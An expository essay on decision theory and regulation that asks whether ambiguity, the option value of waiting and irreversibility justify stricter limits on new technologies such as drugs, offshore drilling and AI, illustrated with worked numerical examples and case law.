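# Ambiguity, Option Value and Irreversibility as Reasons for Stricter Limits on New Technologies

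## What a novelty premium is and what could justify one

A novelty premium is a stricter limit on a new technology than on an old one when the best estimate of the risk is the same for both. Governments must decide whether to apply one when they regulate a product before people have much experience of it, such as a drug, a pesticide, a reactor design or an AI model. The standard method in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, weighs each possible outcome by its probability, and the technology's age does not enter the calculation. Three arguments for a premium are based on the unknown odds of a new technology, the information that waiting would bring, and the possibility of irreversible harm.

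Suppose two technologies have the same benefits and the same possible harm, but one has a long record and the other has almost none. Suppose also that a regulator's best estimate of the probability of harm, meaning the single number it would give if it had to name one, is the same for both. If the regulator would allow the old technology but refuse the new one, the gap between the two limits is the novelty premium. The new technology could instead get the looser limit. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) argued that at any given level of expected risk a drug regulator should prefer the drug with the less established odds, because there is more to learn about it.

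### How regulators treat old and new risks

Actual laws rarely make the comparison this cleanly, though many treat new things more strictly. *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (Huber 1983) describes how the US Congress had agencies set standards for old hazards and screen new ones. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) mostly set standards, and in 1980 the Supreme Court held that it had to demonstrate a "significant risk" before it could tighten the limit on benzene. The Food and Drug Administration, which screened, could reject a new food additive simply because the maker had not proved it safe. Standard-setting laws also usually capped the costs an agency could impose, while screening laws rarely did. In 1981 the Court upheld a cotton-dust standard under which OSHA itself estimated that 15 percent of textile workers would still get byssinosis, a lung disease,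 but a stricter standard would have cost the industry too much.

None of this shows that the stricter treatment of new risks was a premium, or that it was justified. Huber thought the main cause was a belief in Congress that it costs less to keep out a unit of new risk than to remove a unit of old risk. He called the belief plainly wrong, since patients who wait years for a drug already on sale abroad are harmed by the delay. He also doubted the explanation closest to a decision-theoretic one, that people understand old hazards better, because information is poor even on hazards as old as asbestos and wood fires. So age is only a rough sign of a good record, and any argument that rests on ignorance applies to a badly studied old technology as much as to a new one.

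Regulators do not always lean against novelty either. Wansley (2016) argues in *Regulation of Emerging Risks* that American agencies had not regulated fracking, e-cigarettes or autonomous vehicles because an agency must gather a good deal of information before it can make a rule, and the young industry uses the delay to consolidate and entrench itself politically. The two accounts are compatible if the outcome depends on who has to produce the evidence. When little is known about a product, it stays off the market if the seller must prove safety but stays on it if the agency must prove danger. The burden of proof can therefore make regulation strict or lenient without anyone having asked what a given estimate of harm warrants.

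### Expected value and a worked example

The simplest rule for that question is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose that a technology yields 10 in each of two periods if it is harmless. The units do not matter, but billions of dollars will do. With best-estimate probability 0.1 the technology is harmful, and deploying it then yields nothing and costs L, once. Never deploying it is worth 0. Deploying it now is worth

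0.9 × (10 + 10) + 0.1 × (−L) = 18 − 0.1L

which is above zero as long as L is below 180. A regulator who goes by expected value therefore allows the technology when L is under 180 and refuses it when L is over 180. The limit is nine times the 20 that the technology would yield, because harm is nine times less likely than harmlessness.

Many people think a regulator should be more cautious than this about large losses. Expected utility allows for that by replacing each outcome with its utility, a number for how good or bad the outcome is to the person choosing, and averaging the utilities by probability. If a regulator counts every unit of loss double, for example, deploying is worth 18 − 0.2L, and the limit falls from 180 to 90. This stricter limit does not include a novelty premium. The calculation uses only the probabilities and the outcomes, which are the same for the old and new technologies,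 so the limit is 90 for both.

Two other sources of strictness can look like a premium. One is a higher best estimate of the probability of harm. If the regulator thinks an untested product has a 0.2 chance of being harmful, deploying it is worth 16 − 0.2L, and the limit is 80 on expected value alone. A higher estimate is often the right response to novelty, because short trials miss slow harms and a product with no record may cause harms nobody has thought of yet. But once the estimate includes an allowance for such harms, adding a premium for the same worry would count it twice.

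The other is the cost of control. Let L be 100, so that both technologies pass, and suppose a device that prevents the loss saves 0.1 × 100 = 10 on average. If fitting it costs 4 in a plant not yet built and 15 in a plant already running, the regulator should require it only in the new plant, even though the hazard is identical. Many real laws work this way. Stavins (2005), in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, used that name for rules that are stricter for units that enter later. The reasons he listed for them were the short-run saving from installing controls during construction, fairness to owners who built under earlier rules, and the political weight of existing plants. The saving can shrink over time. When Congress exempted existing American power plants from the standards it set for new ones, it expected the old plants to close after about thirty years, but many of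 them kept running.

### Risk and ambiguity

Economists have long asked whether it matters where a probability like the 0.1 comes from, and they usually start with Frank Knight. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, separated three ways of arriving at a probability. The chance of rolling a six follows from the symmetry of the die. The chance that a building burns down comes from counting fires among similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works can use neither method, because his case is so nearly unique that there is no class of similar cases to count. He has to estimate the probability, and may also estimate how far to trust that estimate. Knight called odds that people can calculate or measure "risk" and the rest "uncertainty".

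Knight used the distinction to explain profit. A champagne producer knows roughly what share of the bottles will burst and can treat the loss as a fixed cost, as an insurer does with fires. Nobody can do this with a one-of-a-kind venture, and Knight traced entrepreneurs' profits to that fact. He was writing about competition and did not use the distinction to propose a rule for regulators.

John Maynard Keynes drew a neighbouring distinction in the same year. Consider two urns. One holds black and white balls in equal numbers; the other holds black and white balls in a proportion nobody knows, with no reason to expect one colour more than the other. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but there is more evidence behind it for the first urn. Keynes called this the weight of the evidence. He thought it plausible that a person deciding what to do should take weight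 into account as well as probability, found it hard to think of a clear example, and was unsure whether the idea had much practical importance. He also held that some probabilities have no numerical value at all. That view is the one people usually remember, in the blunter form it took later. Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, wrote of the price of copper twenty years ahead, or the prospect of a European war, "We simply do not know." (The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), mistakenly dates the passage to 1921.)

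Decision theorists now mostly use "risk" when the probabilities are known or well supported, and "ambiguity" when the evidence does not fix them. The line between the two is blurred. Knight saw every gradation between a uniform class of cases and a wholly unique judgment, and an analyst may be sure that a probability lies between 1 and 5 percent but be unable to narrow it further. New technologies tend to fall towards the ambiguous end. Farber (2022) writes in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* that analysts can apply cost-benefit analysis, which many regulators use, when they can quantify the probabilities with reasonable confidence, but have a much harder time with unprecedented events such as runaway AI and climate tipping points.

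A regulator facing ambiguity can still have a best estimate. Knight noted that someone forced to bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn, knowing only that the urn contains red and black balls, must in practice act as though the chances were equal. That person would use this estimate even though it may deserve little confidence.

### The same limit for both

The 0.1 can mean different things for the two technologies. For the old one, it is a settled accident rate. Over decades, one installation in ten has gone wrong, for causes that vary from case to case, and another decade of observation would not change the figure. For the new one, it reflects uncertainty about the design itself, which is either harmful or harmless. A regulator who knew enough would put the probability at 1 or 0.

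If the regulator has to decide today and never revisits the decision, this difference does not affect the limit. Both technologies are worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1L = 18 − 0.1L, so both have a limit of 180. The same is true if the new technology has an accident rate, rather than a fixed fact, that is unknown and equally likely to be 0 or 0.2. Deploying it is then worth 20 if the rate is 0 and 16 − 0.2L if the rate is 0.2, which again averages 18 − 0.1L. Only the average of the possible rates affects the expected value of deploying, however widely they are spread around it.

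Knight had reached the same conclusion without the arithmetic. In the chapter after the one that sets out his three kinds of probability, he wrote that when only a single instance is at issue "there is no difference for conduct" between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty. He added that people rarely face a case in complete isolation, since errors in one decision partly cancel errors in others, but he made an exception for decisions that put a person's whole fortune or life at stake. This exception is awkward for anyone who cites Knight in support of strict limits on dangerous new technologies, because a technology that might ruin everything is the closest a society comes to an isolated case, where Knight thought the distinction made no difference to conduct.

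The condition that the choice be one-off also excludes the effects of scale. If there are a hundred sites instead of one, each with a 0.1 chance of harm, about ten will go wrong with the old technology, while with the new one either all hundred will or none will. The expected loss is 10L in both cases, but a regulator who dislikes very large losses has good reason to prefer the old technology because its losses are less likely to arrive together. The same concern would apply to an old technology whose hundred sites all stood on one fault line with a well-measured rate of earthquakes. A fair comparison therefore requires the same spread of total losses as well as the same estimated chance of harm per site, and treating deployment as one step with one possible loss L ensures this.

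A premium therefore needs a further premise that expected value and expected utility leave out of a one-off choice. Legal scholarship on the precautionary principle, the doctrine that regulators should restrict activities whose possible harms are uncertain, has reached a similar conclusion. *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*, a 2002 book chapter, rejects strong versions of the principle because uncertainty alone does not justify precaution, but says regulators should consider society's aversion to large harms and the value of further information. As the doubled losses showed, aversion to large harms tightens the limit on old and new technologies alike, but the value of further information can justify different limits for them.

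There are three candidates for the missing premise. First, a regulator may be ambiguity averse, meaning that it dislikes unknown odds in themselves and so judges the new technology by something worse than its best estimate. Second, waiting may reveal whether the new technology is harmful, while it would reveal nothing more about the old one. Deploying the new technology today can then remove the chance to act on that information, and the value of keeping that chance is called quasi-option value. Third, the harm or the deployment itself may be impossible to undo, so a mistake made now would bind everyone who comes later. But permanence alone cannot justify a premium, because L already includes the full loss from permanent harm for both technologies. It can do so only together with something on which they differ, such as how much there is still to learn.

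## What waiting for information is worth

In the 1970s economists worked out the value of delaying a decision until more is known, using the development of wild land as their example. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a government deciding whether to develop or preserve an area without knowing how valuable it would be if preserved. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Both concluded that if development cannot be undone and better information is coming, an analyst who ignores this future information will overstate the case for developing now. The argument also applies to technology if deploying a technology is treated like developing land, and holding it back like preserving land.

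### The two-period argument

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the argument in notation Hanemann had introduced a few years earlier. In the first of two periods, the government either leaves the land wild (d₁ = 0) or develops all of it (d₁ = 1). It can choose again in the second period only if it has left the land wild. The government knows the first-period benefit, B₁(d₁). The second-period benefit, B₂, depends on whether the land is developed by then and on θ, a fact unknown at the start, such as whether a plant that grows there has a medical use.

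Suppose first that the government will learn nothing about θ before its second choice. Leaving the land wild is then worth

V*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

where E stands for the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities. In the second period the government takes whichever option is better on average. Now suppose that it will learn θ before it chooses. Leaving the land wild is then worth

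V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

The only change is the order of the two operations. The government now takes the better option for each possible θ, and the averaging comes afterwards. Quasi-option value is the gain from the change:

QOV = V̂(0) − V*(0)

The value of being able to act on later information cannot be negative, because choosing the best option in each case does at least as well on average as choosing one option for every case. Developing at once is worth B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)] whether or not the information arrives, since the government could no longer use it. The prospect of learning therefore makes leaving the land wild more attractive without changing the value of developing it at once.

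The argument for waiting does not require risk aversion. A government that is indifferent between 10 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 20 gets the same formula, and Fisher and Hanemann say explicitly that their results do not depend on risk aversion. Unlike the regulator who counts every loss double, a regulator who waits for information may have no special dislike of losses. It may simply recognize that acting now gives up the chance to make a better-informed choice later, which the ordinary calculation leaves out.

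Fisher and Hanemann prove the result under two important assumptions. The first is that the choice is all or nothing. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, extended the result to partial development with diminishing returns, and found that a government that expects to learn should develop less at first. The second is that the government learns the same amount whether or not it develops. Fisher and Hanemann thought this reasonable for wild land, because people discover a plant's uses by studying it, not by clearing its habitat. The assumption is much less safe for technologies that people learn about mainly by using them.

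To show how large the effect might be, they used a partly hypothetical case involving a wild perennial relative of corn found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. They assumed a 25 percent chance that preserving the habitat would bring any gain from a new kind of corn, and a 90 percent chance that developing the land would pay. The expected future benefits were $3.111 billion for development and only $0.763 billion for preservation, but quasi-option value still came to $0.328 billion. The government should therefore develop at once only if the immediate benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion. A planner who ignored the prospect of learning would develop if they were greater by any amount.

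### Waiting when the possible loss is 100

The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of a new technology that yields 10 in each of two periods if it is harmless and has a 0.1 chance of costing L instead. Let L be 100. Suppose that laboratory research, which goes on whether or not anyone deploys the technology, will settle the question by the end of the first period. The regulator's options are worth

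- deploying now: 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8
- waiting, learning the truth, and deploying only if the technology is harmless: 0.9 × 10 = 9
- waiting without learning anything: 0

The last figure is 0 because a regulator that had learned nothing would turn down a second-period gamble worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1.

Quasi-option value is the value of waiting and learning minus the value of waiting without learning, so it is 9 − 0 = 9. Deploying now would give the regulator 8. The net value of waiting is the value of waiting and learning minus the better of deploying now and never deploying, so it is 9 − 8 = 1. The information is therefore worth 9 to a regulator that has already committed itself to waiting, but only 1 to a regulator that is still free to deploy today.

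Economists confused these two quantities for some time. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck defined the second in their 1994 book on investment, which likened a firm's chance to invest later to a financial option. Anthony Fisher argued in 2000 that it was the same as quasi-option value, but Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that it was not. In *What's the Option?* (2013), Traeger then worked out which decision rule goes with each quantity.

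With the Dixit–Pindyck number the rule is short. If the net value of waiting is above zero, wait. If it is zero, fall back on the ordinary rule and deploy if the expected value is positive. The rule for quasi-option value needs one more quantity, which Traeger calls the simple option value: the worth of being able to deploy later without having learned anything, compared with never deploying. The regulator should deploy now only if the expected value of doing so exceeds quasi-option value and simple option value added together. With L at 100 the simple option value is 0, and since 8 is less than 9 the regulator waits. The two rules always agree, but the numbers behind them can be far apart, as they are for other sizes of loss in the same example:

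| Loss if harmful (L) | Deploy now | Wait and learn | Wait without learning | Quasi-option value | Net value of waiting | Better choice today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 0 | deploy |
| 100 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 1 | wait |
| 150 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 6 | wait |
| 200 | −2 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | wait |

When L is 50, quasi-option value is 5, but the regulator should still deploy. An advocate of delay therefore has to show that the information gained by waiting is worth more than what is lost by delaying, not just that it would be useful.

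The opposite mistake is also possible, as a textbook example from Dixit and Pindyck shows. A factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year. Widgets sell for 200 now, and next year the price will move to 100 or 300, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10 percent interest, building now is worth 600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth 773, so the net value of waiting is 173. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) puts the quasi-option value at 227. Comparing 227 with 600 would wrongly favor building at once, because it leaves out the 545 that the right to build next year is worth even without new information.

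That paper concludes that quasi-option value is of limited use in applied work. Traeger also thinks the Dixit–Pindyck number is a more straightforward guide to a decision, but he prefers quasi-option value for showing where the gain from waiting comes from. The net value of waiting is more useful for setting a limit on a technology, because the limit falls where that value reaches zero.

### From a limit of 180 to a limit of 90

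Waiting and learning is worth 9 however large the possible loss L is, because a regulator that knows the truth never incurs it. Deploying now is worth 18 − 0.1L, which equals 9 when L is 90, so the regulator should allow immediate deployment only if L is below 90.

The old technology's accident rate is already settled, so waiting would only lose a period's benefits, and the limit stays at 180. The new technology's limit is half as high, a novelty premium of a factor of two, even with the same best estimate and no dislike of risk or unknown odds.

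The stricter limit is also temporary. At the end of the first period the regulator knows whether the technology is harmful. If it is harmless, there is no loss to limit, and if it is harmful, nobody should deploy it at any L above zero. Nine times out of ten the technology is harmless and reaches the market one period late. The argument does not support a limit that stays at 90 after the regulator knows the answer, or one kept in place to wait for an answer that nobody is looking for.

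Above 180, expecting to learn makes the regulator more lenient. A regulator that expected to learn nothing would refuse such a technology permanently and get 0, while one that expects an answer refuses it for only one period and gets 9. The OECD's guide for governments, *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, makes the same point about a forest, where waiting is always better than committing to preserve it forever if there is some chance that farming will turn out to be the better use.

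The premium depends on how likely waiting is to bring an answer. If the research settles the question with probability q and otherwise reveals nothing, the limit is 180 − 90q. With an even chance of an answer the limit is 135, and with no chance it is 180. Whether the pause is on a pesticide or on the training of AI models, the premium is proportional to what people are likely to learn during it.

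The premium also depends on the harm being irreversible. Suppose the loss would occur only at the end of the second period, and the regulator could avoid it entirely by withdrawing the technology once the research came in. Deploying now would then be worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, twice as much as waiting, for any L. The regulator could use the same information without delaying deployment.

### The bad news principle

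Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the US Federal Reserve, reached the same rule while studying business investment. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) seeks to explain why firms' spending on plant and machinery swings so much over the business cycle. A firm with an irreversible project can commit today or wait for more information, but waiting loses it some output or raises the price of building. Bernanke showed that the firm should commit only if the cost of delay exceeds the product of the probability that the next period's news will reveal the commitment as a mistake and the expected size of that mistake.

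The rule gives the threshold of 90 for the technology. Delaying deployment gives up the first period's benefits, 0.9 × 10 = 9. Deploying now has a 0.1 chance of being a mistake of size L, so it is right if 0.1L is less than 9, which means L is less than 90.

The rule does not depend on good news. Information has value only when it could change a decision, and for a regulator inclined to deploy, only bad news could do that. If the research shows the technology to be harmless, the regulator would have deployed anyway. Economists call this the "bad news principle", a name from Bernanke's 1983 article. It holds whatever a firm's attitude to risk, even if the firm enjoys taking risks.

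Under the principle, the only benefits that count against waiting are those the wait would destroy, so large benefits some years from now are not a reason to skip a short wait. Suppose the technology, if harmless, would yield 50 in the second period instead of 10, while everything else stays the same and L is 100. Deploying now is worth 0.9 × 60 − 10 = 44, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45. The regulator should still wait, and the limit is still 90, because a harmless technology yields the 50 either way. For an old technology with the same prospects, the limit would be 540. Bernanke observed that a project with an arbitrarily large expected value may be worth deferring while another with a small one should go ahead at once. A later paper, *More on Bernanke's “Bad News Principle”*, disputes Bernanke's account of what a firm trades off when it waits, but it also finds that changes confined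 to sufficiently high profits can leave the point at which firms invest unchanged.

Bernanke also gave an example that comes very close to the definition of a novelty premium. In it, an investor's beliefs work like an urn of marbles, with white marbles for good outcomes and black ones for bad. Each new observation adds a marble of the matching color, and the share of black marbles is the estimated chance of a bad outcome. An urn with 9 white marbles and 1 black gives an estimate of 0.1, as does an urn with 900 white and 100 black. One more black marble raises the first estimate to about 0.18 and leaves the second almost unchanged. Bernanke proved that, for the same share of black marbles, the investor should commit less irreversibly when the urn holds fewer marbles, because new evidence could still change the estimate substantially. Keynes had found it hard to think of a clear case in which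 the weight of the evidence, as well as the probability, should affect a decision, and Bernanke's example provides one.

Graham-Tomasi describes the same adjustment as a tax. An official who ignores the prospect of learning will still make the right decision if each unit of early development carries a tax equal to the expected loss in the cases where the official would later want to reverse it. If no possible finding could make the official regret the decision, the tax is zero, and even wide uncertainty gives no reason to wait.

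### Delay in court and in official guidance

The best-known legal test of the argument in the United States concerned offshore oil. The Department of the Interior draws up a five-year program of offshore areas to lease to drillers, and its program for 2012 to 2017 had fifteen possible lease sales, twelve in the Gulf of Mexico and three off Alaska. The Center for Sustainable Economy, an environmental group, challenged the program and argued, among other things, that the law required Interior to put a figure on the value of delay. Michael Livermore, the lawyer who argued the case, had written in an article that officials treat drilling as a now-or-never choice and so extract too early (Livermore 2013).

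The D.C. Circuit accepted the economic argument for waiting in *Center for Sustainable Economy v. Jewell* (2015), finding "a tangible present economic benefit to delaying the decision to drill". The court noted that time might bring cheaper and safer drilling, better tankers, a clearer picture of the damage that fossil fuels do, and alternatives that reduce the need for oil. But it upheld Interior's leasing program, because it did not find that economists could "yet" quantify the benefit of delay so readily that leaving the number out was unreasonable. Livermore wrote in The Conversation's *Offshore drilling* that the judges had rejected the now-or-never fallacy without striking down the plan. The ruling leaves agencies with a weak duty. It suggests that they might have to produce a figure once the methods are more settled, but the court has not been demanding since. In *Healthy Gulf*, which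 upheld a later leasing program, it said that the statute does not insist on "analytical perfection at every turn".

Delay is unusually easy to justify for oil, though, because oil left in the ground can still be sold later, so waiting mostly postpones the benefit. If the technology in the example yielded its full 20 whenever it started, and the only loss from waiting were a 5 percent discount, waiting and learning would be worth 0.95 × 18 = 17.1 and the limit would fall from 180 to 9. Delay does far more harm when the benefits of the missed period can't be recovered, as with the patients in Huber's example who wait years for a drug already on sale abroad.

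*The BP Gulf Coast Oil Spill* (2012), a policy brief opposing early drilling, argued that waiting is worth more for deep-sea operations like the one that caused the 2010 spill, because the techniques are newer and inexperience makes the risks more uncertain. That is partly right, but the extra value depends on how much of the uncertainty would be resolved during the delay, and some of the inexperience would go away only with drilling.

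Official guidance recognises the value of delay but requires little. The OECD guide devotes a chapter to it and says that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. It treats quasi-option value as the gain from making decisions in the right order, not as a separate benefit to add to a project's others. However, its formula takes the value of waiting and subtracts the value of developing now or preserving forever, whichever is greater. The result is the Dixit–Pindyck value. In the example with L at 100, an official using this formula would report a quasi-option value of 1, whereas Fisher and Hanemann's formula gives 9.

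According to the guide, there is little evidence on the size of the effect. In one study it describes, of forests in Costa Rica, accounting for uncertainty justified more conservation, but correctly estimating the forest's ordinary values had a much larger effect. In another, a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the compensation respondents wanted for giving up a year of learning was more than 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvement.

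American agencies follow Circular A-4 of the Office of Management and Budget. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to replace the 2023 revision with the 2003 version, which allows an agency to consider deferring a decision until it has better data. The agency can count a benefit from delay if time will reduce the uncertainty and some of the costs are irreversible, but it must also analyse the harm that delay may do to health, safety and the environment. The circular's example of an irreversible cost is a sunk investment, and the deferred decision is usually a regulation. Applied this way, Arrow and Fisher's argument can support delaying a rule while companies go on selling the product.

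## When learning favours use over restraint

The argument for delay assumed that a regulator could learn about a technology without using it, and that early use would affect the future only by closing off options. If either assumption fails, the prospect of information can justify more use now, and the new technology may deserve a looser limit than the old one. Economists reached this result by asking a more general question than Arrow, Fisher and Henry had, which was whether someone who finds out that better information is coming should do more today or less.

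### Epstein's condition

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a test that answers this. Let x be the amount of use in the first period, and let p be the regulator's belief at the start of the second, meaning a probability for each possible severity of harm. J(x, p) is the most the regulator can expect from the second period, given x and p. Jₓ(x, p) is what one more unit of early use adds to that amount, and it can be negative. Epstein's condition is that Jₓ is concave in p. That means that for any two beliefs p and p′, and any weight t between 0 and 1,

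Jₓ(x, tp + (1 − t)p′) ≥ tJₓ(x, p) + (1 − t)Jₓ(x, p′)

Better information always lowers the best amount of early use if early use adds at least as much to future value under a middling belief as it adds, on average, under the more extreme beliefs on either side. If it adds at most as much, better information always raises the best amount. If neither condition holds for all beliefs, the effect depends on what kind of information is coming.

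The test works because better research spreads out a regulator's possible future beliefs without changing their average. That average must equal its present belief, because if the regulator expected research to push its belief in a particular direction, it would already have reason to change it. When the amount that early use adds to the future is a concave function of belief, spreading beliefs out lowers the average of that amount. The regulator therefore expects less future benefit from early use and should use less.

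The technology with a possible loss of 100 passes the test. Its probability of being harmful, p, is currently 0.1. If the regulator has already deployed it, the second period is worth 10(1 − p), because any loss has already happened. Otherwise, the second period is worth the greater of 10(1 − p) − 100p and zero. With no news, p stays at 0.1 and having deployed adds 9 − 0 = 9. With a full answer, p becomes 0 or 1 and having deployed adds nothing, because a harmless technology yields 10 either way and a harmful one yields zero either way. The prospect of a full answer therefore reduces the future value of deploying early by 9, which is the quasi-option value found earlier.

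### Prudence and risk aversion

Epstein's condition is hard to apply when early use does more than close off options. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked it out for a good that may turn out to be toxic. People consume c₁ of it in the first period and c₂ in the second. A fraction δ of the early consumption remains toxic, so total exposure is δc₁ + c₂, and in the second period each unit of exposure costs people k units of consumption. Nobody knows k at first, but scientists report on it before people choose c₂. The best plan maximises

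u(c₁) + E[max v(c₂ − k(δc₁ + c₂))]

where u and v give the utility of consumption in each period and people choose c₂ after reading the report. Greenhouse gases and asbestos roughly fit this pattern, because the harm depends on accumulated exposure.

Expecting a report has two opposite effects on c₁. People who will know k can fit their later consumption to it, so they expect to be better off on average and have less reason to hold back today. But they will also consume much more after good news than after bad, which makes their future more variable. Many people respond to that by saving, which here means consuming less of the suspect good now.

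Two measures of the shape of v determine which effect is stronger. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much a person dislikes a small gamble. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly a riskier future makes a person save. Gollier and colleagues showed that, if the risk is small or k has only two possible values, better information reduces early consumption when P is at least 2A and increases it when P is at most 2A. For the common utility functions below, the same result holds for any distribution of k.

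| Utility of consumption s | A | P | Effect of expected information on early use |
|---|---|---|---|
| square root, √s | 1/(2s) | 3/(2s) | less |
| logarithmic, ln s | 1/s | 2/s | none |
| power with γ = 2, −1/s | 2/s | 3/s | more |
| exponential, −e^(−as) | a | a | more |
| quadratic, −(m − s)² | 1/(m − s) | 0 | more |

The first three are power functions, for which A is γ/s and P is (γ + 1)/s. Logarithmic utility is the case γ = 1. The condition for restraint is then that γ, the degree of relative risk aversion, is no more than 1. So more risk-averse people, those with γ above 1, should consume more when they expect news. Gollier and colleagues noted that estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100. They also proved that there is no general rule outside a wider family, which includes every function in the table. Outside that family, better information lowers early consumption in some cases and raises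 it in others.

Suppose a regulator with γ of 2 compares two food additives with the same best estimate of toxicity. Scientists have finished studying the old one but are still studying the new one. If people can always offset early exposure later, the regulator should allow more of the new additive than the old one today, which is the opposite of a novelty premium.

Irreversibility restores part of the case for restraint. When Gollier and colleagues added the constraint that people cannot remove the substance faster than it decays, better information still lowered early consumption whenever P was at least 2A, under the same restrictions on the risk or the utility function. In their simulation with square-root utility, moving from no information to the most they considered cut early consumption from 10 to 4 without the constraint and from 10 to below 2 with it. With logarithmic utility, the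 constraint produced some restraint where there had been none. With γ of 2, the two effects worked in opposite directions, and a little more information could lower or raise early consumption, depending on how much information people already expected.

Later work gives the argument for waiting slightly more support. According to *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect*, the effect of irreversibility holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but it fails when people have a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning they are reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another. For the power functions this elasticity is 1/γ, so a low elasticity means a high γ.

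These results matter most for harms that build up gradually and that people can offset by cutting back later. They do not affect the choice between full deployment and none, where the argument for waiting holds for any utility function.

Restraint can also be costly to undo. If a power company installs equipment to cut emissions and research then finds the pollution harmless, the company cannot recover the money. *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, by Saphores and Carr, models a pollutant that accumulates and equipment with unrecoverable costs. They found no simple rule when uncertainty about the pollutant was small, but when it was large enough, the best policy was to cut emissions immediately.

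### When only use reveals the facts

In all these cases the information arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology. In 1984 the economist A. M. Freeman considered a case in which people can learn about a development only by starting it, and two others, J. R. Miller and F. Lad, independently made the same point. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, a reply to Freeman published in 1987, called this "dependent learning". They agreed that it strengthens the case for some development, but said that its importance depends on two factual questions, namely whether people can get the information only through development and how much development they need.

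Their example of dependent learning is oil exploration, where a company drills wells to find out whether a field is worth exploiting. They thought uncertainty was more often about environmental costs, and that people resolve it through research. New technologies are harder to classify, because their harms often come from use. A laboratory may find that a drug damages the liver, but a rare reaction may appear only after many people have taken it.

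If people can learn about the technology only by using it, the result of the example with L at 100 changes. Waiting is then worth 0 and deploying is still worth 8, so the regulator should deploy. The same is true for any L below 180, which is also the limit for the old technology, so the novelty premium disappears.

The regulator may have a third option, a pilot at one-tenth scale. Suppose the pilot reveals by the end of the first period whether the technology is harmful, and that a harmful pilot causes a loss of one-tenth of L. The pilot yields 1 if the technology is harmless and loses 10 if it is harmful, so its expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1. The regulator then deploys fully only if the technology is harmless, which adds an expected 0.9 × 10 = 9. The total is 8.9, which is better than deploying fully at once.

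Now suppose that even a pilot can trigger the whole harm. For example, releasing a few insects with a self-spreading genetic change may be nearly as risky as releasing many. If the technology is harmful, the pilot causes a loss of 100, so the total is 0.9 − 10 + 9 = −0.1. That is worse than doing nothing, and much worse than full deployment, which has the same risk but ten times the first-period benefit.

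The best first step for other sizes of loss depends on how the regulator can learn:

| How the regulator can learn | Deploy fully now if L is | Run the pilot if L is | Hold back if L is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | below 180 | never | above 180 |
| From research, without use | below 90 | never | above 90 |
| From a pilot with one-tenth of the harm | below 90 | from 90 to 990 | above 990 |
| From a pilot that risks the whole harm | below 180 | never | above 180 |

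In the third row, novelty makes the regulator stricter about full deployment and more lenient about trials. The limit on full deployment is 90, half the limit for the old technology. But when L is 500, the regulator should pilot the new technology, although it would refuse the old one at any scale because a pilot would teach it nothing. Viscusi and Zeckhauser prefer the drug with less established odds for the same reason.

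The regulator can also wait for research instead of running a pilot. If research has a probability q of settling the question during the wait, waiting is worth 9q when L is 100. The regulator should prefer a pilot that risks one-tenth of the harm unless q is above about 0.99. If the pilot risks the whole harm, waiting is better than the pilot for any q above zero, but better than full deployment only if q is above about 0.89.

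But a small pilot may not teach much. Freeman assumed that any development reveals the information. Fisher and Hanemann replied that the right policy depends on how quickly the returns to further development diminish, and that an intermediate amount may be best. If a one-tenth pilot had a one-in-ten chance of exposing a harmful design, a pilot that exposed no harm would leave the regulator indifferent about expanding. The pilot would be worth 0.8, compared with 8 for full deployment.

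### Economic models of AI adoption

Economists' recent models of technology adoption, built with AI in mind, differ in their recommendations mainly because they make different assumptions about learning. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023; journal version 2024) assumed that learning comes with time. In their model, many sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. With probability μ, the new technology is headed for a disaster, after which it does damage in every sector that uses it. Some of those sectors cannot switch back. They suggested that schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that students were learning less.

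If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate λ that does not depend on how many sectors have adopted. Each year without one makes people more optimistic, and μ changes at the rate

μ̇ = −λμ(1 − μ)

A sector should adopt a new technology once the extra output outweighs the expected cost of being stuck with a harmful one, and the sectors with the least potential damage should go first. Adoption is gradual, but it eventually speeds up if the new technology's growth advantage is large enough.

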